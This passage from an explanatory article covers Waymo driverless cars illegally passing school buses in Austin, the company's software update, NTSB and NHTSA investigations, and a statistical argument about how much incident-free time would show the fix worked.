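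Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what it called "successful validation", which it did not describe. On 20 November, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the passes continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January.

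In early December, the district let Waymo test two cars in its parking lot with seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise different buses, but it is less likely to reproduce what happened on a busy road on 12 January 2026.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Testing the repaired feature alone could not have caught this, because the failure involved a person outside the car. Five human drivers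 also passed the bus, so a test that compared the car with surrounding drivers might have counted passing as correct.

The rule for trials without failures also applies to events over time. If passes happened independently at 1.5 a week, the chance of none in two school weeks would be about 5%, so two school weeks without a pass would have been modest evidence that the update worked. If the update had cut the rate to one pass every two weeks, confirming any further improvement would have taken about six school weeks without a pass.

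On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

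Several months without a citation, even with a summer break, would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars had improved if they met as many school buses as before and the buses' cameras and the police still recorded illegal passes in the same way. The public reports don't give the number of encounters, so readers can't use them to calculate failure rates before and after the update. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.
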